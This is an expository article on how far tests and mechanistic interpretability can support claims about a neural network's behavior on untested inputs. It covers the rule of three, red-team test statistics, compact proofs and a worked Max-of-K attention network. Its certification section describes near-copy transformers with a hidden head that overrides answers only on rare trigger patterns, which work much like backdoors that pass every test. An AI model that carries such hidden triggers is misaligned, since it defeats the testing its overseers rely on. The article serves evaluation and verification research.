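# Predicting a neural network's behavior on untested inputs from its internal mechanism

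## What tests on a finite sample leave open

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large collection of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives mostly good outputs on example inputs, but nobody writes down the algorithm that results. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover that algorithm by tracing how the weights turn an input into an output. The result is a mechanistic explanation, a description of the algorithm tied to the network's weights and internal activity. People who rely on a network will mostly give it inputs that no one has tried, and knowing the mechanism might support predictions about those inputs that tests cannot.

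Every claim about a network's behavior has an input domain, the set of inputs that the claim covers. For a network that adds two 12-bit numbers, the domain has about 17 million pairs, and a computer can test all of them. For a chatbot, the domain is every text up to some length, which is too many for any computer to test. Inputs from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs that differ from them systematically are called out-of-distribution.

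When tests cover only part of the domain, two systems can agree on every tested input and differ on the next one. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case in which a machine stores an enormous but finite list of all the one-hour typed conversations in which one side's replies are sensible. The machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. For an hour it replies as sensibly as a person, though Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The list runs out after an hour, and the questioner could not have predicted this from the transcript.

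### What a clean run of random tests establishes

If a network passes every test in a random sample, the result puts a statistical upper limit on its failure rate. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it receives in use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from the same distribution. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians take the upper limit on p to be the value at which all n tests would pass only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

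This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in a medical journal in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who claimed operations with no deaths or complications. They state the rule for samples larger than 30.

For 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. That is low enough for many purposes, but a system that failed at that rate would fail 300,000 times in a billion uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the traffic of deployed language models at billions of queries a day.

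The formula also gives the probability that a model with a given failure rate passes every test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this for red-team tests, in which testers send a model adversarial prompts and count the harmful answers. Each cell below shows the probability for the failure rate on the left.

| True failure rate | 520 tests | 2,100 tests | 10,000 tests | 100,000 tests |
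|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur uses the top row of the table against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. If a model fails once in a hundred prompts, 299 independent tests are enough to bring the chance that it passes them all below 5%. Tests are much less useful for the rarer failures lower in the table. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 items, and a model that fails once in 10,000 prompts would pass every item about four times out of five.

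These figures assume that the tests are independent draws, which they often are not. Test writers tend to produce prompts from a modest number of templates, and a model that handles one prompt from a template will probably handle the others. The usual correction divides the number of prompts, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Ten thousand prompts then count as roughly 2,900 independent ones, and the limit on the failure rate rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%.

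A mismatch between the tests and actual use is a worse problem, because adjusting the sample size n cannot correct for it. Suppose that a network fails only in one region of the input domain, and that the tests almost never reach this region but real users are almost always in it. The network could then pass every test and still fail almost every time in use. Kaur compared two widely used sets of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a word-based measure, the average similarity was 0.18 among the benchmark prompts and 0.057 between those prompts and the real queries. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

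A language model that passes a test once may still fail on the same input later, because it usually picks its words at random from a probability distribution. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports safety failures when fixed prompts were run repeatedly, at every temperature tried (temperature is the setting that controls how random the choice of words is). Applying the rule of three also requires n, which developers do not always publish. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that readers cannot even be sure a reported 0% means zero failures if the report gives neither the denominator nor the rounding convention.

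### The parts of a transformer

The rule of three puts an upper bound on a failure rate. A recent theorem addresses the separate question of whether tests could ever establish that a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, is right on every input.

A transformer works on tokens, the units of its vocabulary, which are words or pieces of words in a language model and may be digits or bits in a small experimental network. The network replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents the token and, in many designs, its position in the sequence. At each position, the embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total to which later parts of the network add their results.

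A layer is one round of these additions, usually by a set of attention heads and then by an MLP layer. An attention head moves information between positions. McCormick (2025), quoting earlier work by Anthropic researchers, describes a head as two largely independent computations: one determines how much weight each position gets, and the other determines what the head copies from a position into the residual stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call a feedforward network, acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

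After the last layer, the network computes logits, one score for each possible output, and its answer is the output with the highest score. In a language model, the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and the model draws one token at random according to them, appends it to the text and starts again. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes this process formally.

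Researchers often use ablation to study what a part of a network does. They remove the part, or replace its output with something uninformative such as its average, and measure how the logits change. An ablation is still an experiment on particular inputs, so, as with an ordinary test, its results may not hold for other inputs.

### How many examples it takes to certify a network

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, asked how many tests it would take to rule out every error. The target function is the correct behavior, and the candidates are all the functions that a given architecture can compute under some choice of weights. A certificate is a set of inputs with correct answers that only the target matches, so a candidate that passes every test in it must be right on every input. They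 measure difficulty by the size of the smallest certificate.

Some functions can be certified with few examples. One is the function on n bits that answers "yes" when exactly one bit is on or when all of them are. Suppose the candidates are circuits with at most two threshold gates, where a threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum reaches a set value. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis prove that the smallest certificate then consists of the inputs with zero, one, two, n − 1 or n bits on. For 20 bits, that is 232 of the 1,048,576 inputs. Every finite class of N functions contains at least one that can be certified with at most log₂ N examples. It can be found by repeatedly picking an input on which the remaining candidates disagree and keeping the smaller group, which at least halves the number of candidates each time.

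If the circuits are allowed a third gate, the smallest certificate for the same target function grows from 232 inputs to all 1,048,576, because the tests have to rule out many more alternatives.

The theorem for transformers has the same form. Suppose a transformer architecture is enlarged by one attention head in the final layer and six dimensions in the residual stream. For any function the original architecture can compute, a certificate against the enlarged class needs at least 2ᵗ examples, for any t up to the input length n. That is more than a billion examples at t = 30, and the whole domain at t = n.

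The proof builds near-copies of the correct network, one for each of the 2ᵗ possible bit patterns on t chosen input positions. Each near-copy gives the correct answer unless the input has its pattern at those positions, in which case it gives a fixed answer that is wrong for at least half of such inputs. The extra head detects the pattern. Four of the added numbers mark each position as a match, a mismatch or irrelevant. The head attends to mismatches if there are any and to matches otherwise, copying a 0 from a mismatch and a 1 from a match, so it outputs 1 only when the whole pattern is present. The other two added numbers make that 1 override the final logit. Each input has only one pattern at the chosen positions, so a test can expose at most one near-copy, and any set of fewer than 2ᵗ tests leaves at least one near-copy with a perfect score.

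Relaxing the demand makes the number of examples manageable only if the tester accepts a fixed error rate, such as 1% of all inputs, as under the rule of three. But 1% of 2ⁿ inputs is still exponentially many errors. If the tester accepts only a polynomial number of errors in n, the certificate is still exponentially large.

The theorem is a limited guide to practice. It concerns an idealized transformer with a yes-or-no output, whose heads attend only to the highest-scoring positions, and it covers every setting of the weights, including those that training is unlikely to reach. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis leave open whether training narrows this class enough to make certification easier, but their experiment offers some evidence about the networks training produces. They trained small transformers, each with about 205,000 parameters, to judge whether a proposed sum of two binary numbers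 is correct, and accepted only those that made no errors on a fixed training check and a fixed validation check. They then ran 150 accepted networks at each of three number lengths on a large held-out test set. One of the 150 made errors at 8 bits, ten at 10 bits, and 44 at 12 bits.

At 12 bits, the faulty networks made only 1 to 292 mistakes each on 58.7 million test items. This is consistent with the rule of three, by which a clean validation check of 280,000 items, if treated as independent, allows up to about 630 mistakes in 58.7 million. No two of the ten faulty 10-bit networks failed on the same test item. Someone who already knew the errors could expose all ten networks with ten items, but a tester drawing at random would need 3,010,601 of the 3,145,728 items for a 95% chance of catching every faulty network. The random sample must be this large mostly because some networks made very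 few errors, and a single mistake turns up only if the sample includes it.

A certificate in this sense consists only of inputs and outputs, so the theorem doesn't limit what someone could learn from the weights. For example, each near-copy in the proof contains a head that detects a pattern and a final readout that multiplies the head's output by the largest number the format can hold. Someone who read those weights could find the override without trying an input that triggers it. Errors that arise in training are unlikely to be in such an obvious place. Still, the weights determine the logits on every input in the domain, tested or not. The difficulty is extracting that information with less computation than running the network on every input.

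### Proof, estimate and forecast

Claims about untested inputs differ in strength. A proof establishes a statement about an entire stated domain, for example that a network answers correctly on at least 90% of all possible inputs of a certain length. If the reasoning and the arithmetic are correct, no later test can overturn it. Knowing the network's mechanism can sometimes make such a proof short enough to carry out. The 3/n limit also rests on a proof, but that proof is about the sampling procedure and shows that the limit will lie above the true rate in at least 95% of such samples. The limit applies to the average over the source of the tests, not to any particular input.

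An estimate gives a value for some quantity, such as the probability of failure on a random input, with no guarantee about the size of the error. Nazeri and colleagues study the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer. They object that earlier methods yield empirical estimates without theoretical guarantees, and they compute a lower bound on this probability that provably holds. An estimate can be far closer to the truth than a proved bound, but trusting it means relying on the method's record on cases where someone could measure the true value, and hoping that the next case is similar.

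A forecast about conditions that have not yet occurred depends on some regularity continuing to hold. Jones and colleagues made such forecasts from test results alone. For each query in a small test set, they measured the probability that a model's answer would show an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Many queries that the model nearly always refused had a small probability of getting a different response. They put the ten highest probabilities on a doubly logarithmic scale, fitted a straight line relating them to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extended the line to much larger numbers of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse across 90,000, the predicted risk was within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Their forecasts for the single most dangerous query were too low in 34% of cases,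 and an error in that direction can make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

The statistics of extreme values give some support for the straight line. The other assumption, that queries in use come from the same distribution as queries in the test, needs separate justification. Where that assumption fails, past outputs may fit several different continuations equally well, because networks that agree throughout training can diverge afterwards. Any evidence of the difference before they diverge would have to come from inside the network.

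## How a known mechanism can support a claim about all inputs

Someone who knows which algorithm a network follows can sometimes show that it is right on inputs nobody has tried. The argument has three premises:

1. On every input in the domain D, each of the network's logits is within e of the logit that an algorithm A would give.
2. On every input in D, A gives the correct answer the highest logit, ahead of the next highest by at least m.
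3. m is greater than 2e.

It follows that the network answers correctly on every input in D.

The lead m is called the margin, and a simplified network that follows A exactly is called an idealized model. The third premise has a factor of 2 because the correct answer's logit may be too low by e while a rival's is too high by e. With a margin of 3.0 and an e of 1.2, the correct answer keeps a lead of at least 0.6. With an e of 1.6, the lead could fall to −0.2 and the rival could win. The argument then cannot rule out mistakes, but the network may still make none, since the largest errors may never affect both logits on the same input.

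A stronger result is often possible. The network's answer depends only on the differences between logits, so an error that shifts all of them equally doesn't change it, and a direct limit on the error in a difference may be well below 2e. The margin also varies from input to input, and if it exceeds 2e on 90% of the domain, the network is right on at least that 90%.

An algorithm is usually simple enough to prove correct by general reasoning. It is much harder to show that the network's output stays within e of the algorithm's output on every input, including untested ones.

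### The circularity objection

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a less formal version of this inference, arguing that people need to know how a system's parts work together to anticipate what it will do with new inputs. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone, and ordinary reliability tests did not reveal this. Researchers who studied the inside of the model found neurons that respond both to images and to text, which made the effect of written labels easy to explain and predict.

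The objection is that researchers usually find such mechanisms by recording internal activity or ablating parts of the network on a sample of inputs. Their evidence that the network follows the algorithm on every input therefore also comes from a finite sample. If testing the network on those inputs cannot establish how it behaves on others, it is unclear why experiments on the same inputs should establish how its parts behave on others.

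Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar point using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions. The lowest rung covers questions about what correlates with what, the next about what happens after an intervention, and the highest about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. If activity in one layer of a language model predicts whether it refuses harmful requests, that is a correlation. If editing that activity changes how often the model refuses, the researcher has shown the edit's effect under the tested conditions, but not that this is the only mechanism for refusal or that the edit will work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals).

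Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. Readers could take the wording of about half the claims to mean more than the methods support. The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings, because verbs such as "encodes" can imply more than the writers mean.

### Why the weights can answer it

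Tested inputs only have to suggest a mechanism. Researchers can then try to prove from the weights that the network follows it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that scientists rarely have such complete access to what they study. Researchers know every weight exactly, can compute the output for any input, and can repeat an experiment with identical results. A biologist would need complete knowledge of the reactions in every cell of the body to have comparable access.

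Biologists who propose a mechanism measure some cells with imperfect instruments and infer that other cells work the same way. They have no complete specification from which to calculate what a cell would do in every condition. Kästner and Crook recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, by breaking them into parts and manipulating the parts. That may be a good way to discover a mechanism, but a network, unlike an organism, has a complete specification, so researchers can also confirm the mechanism by calculation.

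A small example shows how. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, construct a network by hand for a task from psychology. The input is two pairs of objects, and the question is whether the pairs show the same relation, so that both pairs match or both pairs differ. A version adapted for whole numbers takes x₁ and x₂ as one pair and x₃ and x₄ as the other. Its first layer computes x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃ and turns negative results into zero. Sums of these give the gap within each pair, a = |x₁ − x₂| and b = |x₃ − x₄|. The rest of the network computes

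|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)

and answers "different relations" if the result is positive and "same relation" otherwise.

If both gaps are zero, the result is zero and the answer is correct. If only one gap is zero, the result is 1% of the other gap, which is positive, so the answer is correct. If neither gap is zero, both pairs differ and the correct answer is "same relation". Some algebra shows that the network gets this wrong only when one gap is more than 199 times the other.

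The algebra therefore shows, without any testing, that the network is right on all 1.6 billion inputs of four whole numbers from 0 to 199, because no gap in that range is more than 199 times another nonzero gap. It also shows that if the numbers go up to 210, the network fails on about one input in 18,000, so a random sample of 10,000 tests would more likely than not contain no failure.

Trained networks rarely reduce to one line of algebra, but we can still calculate a bound on how far they depart from an idealized model. For a network with several layers, *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) calculates this bound one layer at a time. If the network and the idealized model differ by at most ε before a layer, and the layer can magnify a difference by at most a factor of K, then they differ by at most Kε + δ after it, where δ is the error added by the simplified description of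 that layer. The bound after the last layer serves as e in the argument above.

A proof of this kind applies to one set of weights, so whether other networks develop the same mechanism must be tested empirically. Trott (2025) investigates this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* by comparing language models trained from different random starting points.

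### A proof that survives a wrong explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this reply into a general template. Its goal is a number b that the network's expected score cannot fall below:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

Here M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer, and f is a rule that scores the network's output. The expectation E is the average score over some distribution of inputs. If f gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected score is the network's accuracy.

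The proof has two parts. One is a computation, C, that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument, Q, that this number is no higher than the expected score for any weights of the given architecture. Running C on the actual weights then gives the lower bound b. People have to work out Q only once for each method, and can then run C on any number of networks with that architecture. Gross and colleagues ran their computations on 151 separately trained networks.

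The mechanistic explanation guides the design of C, because it indicates which parts of the network need an exact calculation and which need only a rough bound. In a variant of the template, a program called a verifier takes the weights and the explanation as separate inputs and returns a bound. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) describes a verifier for networks that combine two elements of a mathematical group, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The verifier builds an idealized model from the explanation and uses it to try to prove, for each pair of elements, that the real network gives the correct result the highest logit.

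A verifier is sound if every bound it returns is true. The argument Q guarantees soundness even when the explanation is false. Suppose a verifier uses the weights to calculate how far the network's logits can be from the idealized model's, and counts an input as correct only if its margin is more than twice that distance. Suppose also that every input has a margin of 3.0. Given a good explanation, the verifier calculates a distance of 1.2 and counts every input as correct. Given a worse explanation, it calculates 1.6 and counts none, so its bound is "accuracy is at least 0%", which is vacuous, meaning true but uninformative.

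A bad explanation can therefore leave a researcher without a useful bound, but it cannot make the bound false. The bound is equally valid whether the explanation came from experiments on a biased sample or from a lucky guess. This removes the circularity, although people still have to trust the argument Q and the code that carries out C.

An explanation always leaves out some of what a trained network does, and the verifier has to allow for what is missing. Gross and colleagues call their solution a pessimal ablation. It assigns each unexplained part whichever possible values would hurt performance most, rather than an uninformative value such as the average. The real network cannot do worse, so the resulting score is a lower bound on its performance.

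For example, suppose an unexplained part adds between −0.4 and 0.5 to each logit, averaging near zero. An ordinary ablation would make the part look unimportant. A pessimal ablation lowers the correct logit by 0.4 and raises its nearest rival by 0.5, which cuts the margin between them from, say, 3.0 to 2.1.

Searching for the worst values separately for each input could take longer than running the network on all of them. Gross and colleagues avoid this by using "relaxed inputs", which may combine values that never occur together in a real input. Every real input needs a relaxed counterpart whose computed score is no higher than its own. They then prove that the lowest scores occur among a small number of boundary cases, so C has to check only those.

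### The cost of a tighter bound

A sound proof can be useless. For example, a program that returns 0 for every network gives a valid lower bound on accuracy with no computation. Brute force, at the other extreme, runs the network on every input and returns its exact accuracy. It requires no understanding of the network, but the computation quickly becomes infeasible as inputs get longer. With a vocabulary of 64 tokens, there are about 17 million inputs of four tokens and about 10³⁶ inputs of twenty.

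A compact proof lies between these extremes and takes less computation to check than brute force. Gross and colleagues measure its tightness as the proved bound divided by the true accuracy. They measure its length by the number of arithmetic operations in C, because the weights alone take up far more space than any reasonable written argument.

Shortcuts usually make a bound looser. Suppose that one part of a network adds y to the margin and another subtracts y, where y depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The two effects always cancel, but a proof that considers the parts separately has to assume the worst for each. The worst case is 0 for the part that adds and −10 for the part that subtracts, so the proof deducts 10 even though the parts together don't change the margin. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same y can treat them together and avoid this deduction.

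The bound also depends on the explanation's faithfulness, meaning how closely it matches what the network computes. Among proofs of the same type, Gross and colleagues found tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. But across all their proof types, proofs that used more understanding tended to give looser bounds. These proofs were shorter because they used the understanding to skip more of the computation, and each simplification discarded some detail. A loose bound is therefore weak evidence against an explanation unless the proof is about as long as those it is compared with.

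Writing the proofs also takes human effort, because researchers have had to write one by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies this as the main bottleneck and outlines an automatic method, but the method does not yet give a useful bound for even a small full language model.

### What the bound covers

Average accuracy doesn't show which inputs a network gets wrong. A network that is right on at least 95% of 17 million inputs may still be wrong on about 840,000 of them, and those could be the ones users send most often. Verification researchers also produce certificates for particular inputs. A certificate here is a proof that the network is right on a given input, not a set of test examples that rules out faulty networks.

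Gross and colleagues' proofs divide the domain into regions, bound the network's performance in each, and weight these bounds by the regions' probabilities. Suppose one region contains 80% of the inputs and has a proven accuracy of 100%, while the other has a proven accuracy of at least 25%. If all inputs are equally likely, overall accuracy is at least 85%. If users take 90% of their inputs from the second region, spread evenly within it, the guarantee falls to 32.5%. The overall guarantee therefore depends on which inputs users choose, but the 100% bound effectively certifies every input in the first region regardless of their choices.

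This helps when the inputs in actual use differ from those in tests, because someone can reweight the regions to match the new distribution without proving anything new. Gross and colleagues warn that the new bound may be poor if the likely inputs fall in regions where the proof used only rough limits. Their own experiments give every possible input equal weight, which makes sense for short lists of numbers but less sense for a language model, because nearly all sequences of tokens are gibberish.

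A network may handle an input correctly even when a verifier cannot certify it. *FAME* (2026), a paper on verifying explanations of neural networks, distinguishes soundness from completeness. A complete verifier can certify every true property of the relevant kind. Methods that rely on approximate limits are usually sound but incomplete. Their limits may be too loose to prove a true property, so a failure to certify an input is inconclusive.

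The argument Q is about exact real numbers, but computers round, so the theorems of Gross and colleagues strictly apply only to a network that computes without rounding. Rounding affects both the network's outputs and the computation C, so a complete proof would have to bound both errors and subtract those bounds from b. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could do this but left it to future work.

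A proof that the correct answer has the highest logit is also of limited use for a language model that samples its output at random. Suppose there are 64 possible outputs and the correct one's logit is exactly 3.0 higher than each of the others. At the standard temperature of 1, softmax gives the correct output a probability of only 1/(1 + 63e⁻³), or about 24%. Gross and colleagues note that their method extends to log-loss, which depends on the probability of the correct answer, so a bound on log-loss would address this problem. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people interact with systems in which a model may use tools or work with other models, and that an explanation of the model alone may explain little about the whole system.

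If developers train the network further, its weights change and the old bound no longer applies. The argument Q still holds as long as the architecture is the same, so they can run C again, but the new bound may be vacuous if training has altered the mechanism. The template also requires a formal definition of good performance, and most of what people want from language models has no such definition.

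### Reasons to expect a mechanism to generalize

When nobody can prove that a network follows an algorithm on every input in the domain, the claim that it does needs other support. One approach starts by defining more strictly what it means to follow an algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a more detailed one. For the task with two pairs, the simple model has one variable per pair, which records whether that pair matches, and an output that compares the two. Each variable in the simple model corresponds to a group of variables in the network.

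The correspondence has to hold under interventions. Suppose someone forces the variable for the second pair to "match" regardless of the input. In the simple model this changes the output in a predictable way, and forcing the corresponding part of the network into the matching state has to change the network's output in the same way. Geiger and colleagues write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

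where L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is its counterpart in the algorithm. The function τ translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables.

Some translation is necessary because trained networks tend to spread a variable over many neurons. In a network that had learned the task with two pairs, Geiger and other colleagues could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons. They found a match after rotating a layer's activity space, which means measuring the activity along different axes.

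However, the definition becomes trivial if any translation is allowed. Geiger and colleagues discuss a 2025 theorem by Sutter and others about networks that solve a task, are large enough and meet a technical condition on their layers. If the translation can be arbitrarily complicated, such a network implements every algorithm for the task. Knowing that it implements a particular algorithm then doesn't help predict its behavior on untested inputs.

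Geiger and colleagues accept the permissive definition as an account of implementation but want stricter translations when the aim is to predict behavior on new inputs. The variables should be ones the network itself uses, so that new inputs affect them in the same way as old ones. Many researchers allow only linear translations, such as rotations, partly because later layers can easily read information in that form. This cannot be a universal rule, because some small networks store information nonlinearly. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary between systems and tasks.

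They also warn that a variable may exist only on the narrow set of inputs researchers used to find it. For example, the simple model with its "match" variables describes the network for pairs of numbers exactly if every input number is 0 or 1. On larger numbers, the description fails when one gap is more than 199 times the other.

A sound verifier doesn't need a rule about which translations to allow, because a contrived translation cannot make the verifier's bound false. It is likely to make the proof long, however. In the extreme case, the explanation lists the network's output on every input, and checking it requires running the network on all of them.

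Another approach is to identify the qualities that make an explanation more likely to be true. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two research groups that studied the same network and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. To choose between such explanations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list virtues from the philosophy of science. Besides simplicity, these include fruitfulness, which is the probability that an explanation assigns to data nobody had when they devised it. A good explanation should also be hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve its balance of accuracy and complexity, measured as the logarithm of its accuracy, minus its complexity. An explanation that gains a special exception after every surprising result would do badly, because each exception adds complexity.

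These virtues could support a claim about untested inputs if training tends to produce simple mechanisms. Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks, like people, learn in a way that favors short descriptions. But this is only a tendency, and a network can follow a simple algorithm on every tested input while a separate part of it overrides the answer on a few untested ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the field has no agreed measure of simplicity.

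They regard compact proofs as a promising way to judge explanations, because an explanation does better on this test if it is both accurate and simple. In the disputed case, *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* tested one of the two rival explanations with a verifier and got only vacuous bounds, while a new explanation gave useful bounds for most of the networks. This favors the new explanation, though a vacuous bound may also mean that nobody has found a good way to turn a correct idea into a short proof.

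An explanation can match a network's outputs without matching its mechanism. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviorally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the network's activity layer by layer. Some researchers think good predictions are enough, whether or not the steps match. Even explanatory faithfulness is relative to a distribution of inputs, so evidence of a match on one distribution does not by itself show a match on another.

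To address that gap, Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which causal quantity they are estimating, which interventions they have in mind, and which rival explanations their evidence leaves open. Causal inference also has a theory of transportability, which gives conditions for an effect measured in one population to hold in another. In the refusal example, an edit that restores refusal on ordinary harmful requests might fail on a jailbreak if its effect depends on other internal activity that the jailbreak changes. To extend the result to jailbreaks, a researcher would need evidence that this activity stays within the range where the edit works.

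## A small attention network that picks the largest number

Gross and colleagues first applied their template to a task small enough for them to check every answer. The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million. In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who led the study, told the podcast host Daniel Filan that running the network on all of them takes a minute or a minute and a half. The exercise was meant to let the researchers compare each proved bound with the true accuracy, which they could measure without a proof by running every input.

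They call the task Max-of-K, where K is the number of tokens in the input. The network is a one-layer transformer with a single attention head, no MLP, a 32-dimensional residual stream, and 8,320 weights. They trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random inputs, about 2.3% of the domain. Average accuracy over the whole domain was 99.92%, or roughly 13,000 mistakes per network.

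### The mechanism in five tables

Because the network has no MLP layer, anyone with the weights can multiply the matrices together in advance and rewrite the whole network as five tables of numbers. The network gives its answer at the last position, so the last token, q, has a special role. The three large tables have 64 rows and 64 columns each:

- S(q, t) is the attention score that a last token q gives to a token t.
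- V(t, j) is what the head adds to the logit of answer j when all its attention is on t.
- U(q, j) is what the last token adds to the logit of j directly, without passing through the head. This is the direct path.

Two small tables hold the effects of position, one on the attention scores and one on the logits. Without them, the logit of answer j for the input t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄ is

w₁V(t₁, j) + w₂V(t₂, j) + w₃V(t₃, j) + w₄V(t₄, j) + U(q, j)

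where wᵢ is the share of attention on position i. The head computes these shares with a softmax: it raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the shares add up to 1.

Gross and colleagues worked out the mechanism by studying one network, then checked it with summary statistics from all 151. The scores hardly depend on q and rise steadily with t. Raising t by 1 raises the score by 1.236 on average, which multiplies the attention by e^1.236, or about 3.44. A 41 therefore gets about 3.44 times as much attention as a 40 and about 12 times as much as a 39.

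In the table V, the entry for the answer t in the row for a number t is on average 21.7 logits higher than the other entries, so the network outputs whatever number it attends to. It attends mostly to the largest number.

Copying fails for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, because the entry for t is no longer the highest in its row. This affects the answer only if all four numbers are that small. About one input in 7,000 is like this, so a training set of 384,000 random inputs would contain only about 55 of them. Someone who had read the table could suspect, without running the network, that it gets an input such as [3, 3, 3, 3] wrong.

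The other tables matter little. The entries of the direct path have an average size of 2.5 logits. Position changes the attention scores by about 0.3 on average. When the researchers set this effect to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

### A near tie

The mechanism is least reliable when the largest number is only just the largest. The input [40, 41, 40, 40] illustrates this, using the averages above in place of any particular network's weights. The single 41 has a relative weight of 3.44 and the three 40s have a weight of 1 each, so the 41 gets 3.44/6.44 of the attention, about 53%, and the 40s together get the other 47%. Attention on the 41 puts the answer 41 ahead of 40 by 21.7 logits, and attention on a 40 does the reverse. The margin is

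0.534 × 21.7 − 0.466 × 21.7 ≈ 1.5

The network answers correctly, but by a small margin. If the three 40s were 39s, the 41 would get about 80% of the attention and the margin would be about 13.

This calculation left out the direct path. In the network that the researchers studied most closely, the direct path slightly favors both larger numbers and the last token. These tendencies oppose each other here, so the net effect may be small. A proof can account for this only by using the actual entries. If it uses only their typical size, it must allow for the direct path lowering the correct answer's logit by 2.5 and raising the rival's by 2.5. Subtracting about 5 logits eliminates a margin of 1.5 but leaves about 8 of a margin of 13.

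### From 16.8 million inputs to 179,000 cases

The baseline is brute force, which gives an exact result of 0.9992 and takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Gross told Filan that to find a shorter calculation, he would start from a target length, such as a number of operations that grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. This target limited how finely he could divide the inputs into cases, and he then looked for the division that captured as much of the network's behavior as possible.

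The cubic proof relies on what Gross and colleagues call pure sequences. A pure sequence contains at most three different numbers: the largest number m, the last number q, and one other number, which may appear more than once. They prove that the network is right on an input if it is right on every pure sequence that has the same m and q and uses only numbers from that input. For [10, 41, 25, 30], these pure sequences end in 30, and their first three positions contain at least one 41, with any remaining positions filled by only 10s, only 25s or only 30s.

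The proof is about weighted averages. Pick a wrong answer j. The head's contribution to the lead of j over the correct answer m is a fraction N/W. The denominator W adds up e^S(q, t) over the four tokens, and the numerator N adds up the same terms after multiplying each by V(t, j) − V(t, m). Now suppose two positions hold different numbers x and y, neither of them the largest, and neither position is the last. Replacing the y by a second x gives a new fraction Nₓ/Wₓ, and replacing the x by a second y gives N_y/W_y. The original numerator is halfway between the two new numerators, and the original denominator is halfway between the two new denominators, so

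N/W = (Nₓ + N_y)/(Wₓ + W_y)

A fraction of this form lies between Nₓ/Wₓ and N_y/W_y, just as a driver's average speed over a trip lies between the average speeds of its two parts. One of the two replacements is therefore at least as bad for the correct answer as the original input. Repeating the step eventually gives a pure sequence that is at least as bad as the original. If the network answers that sequence correctly, it also answers the original correctly.

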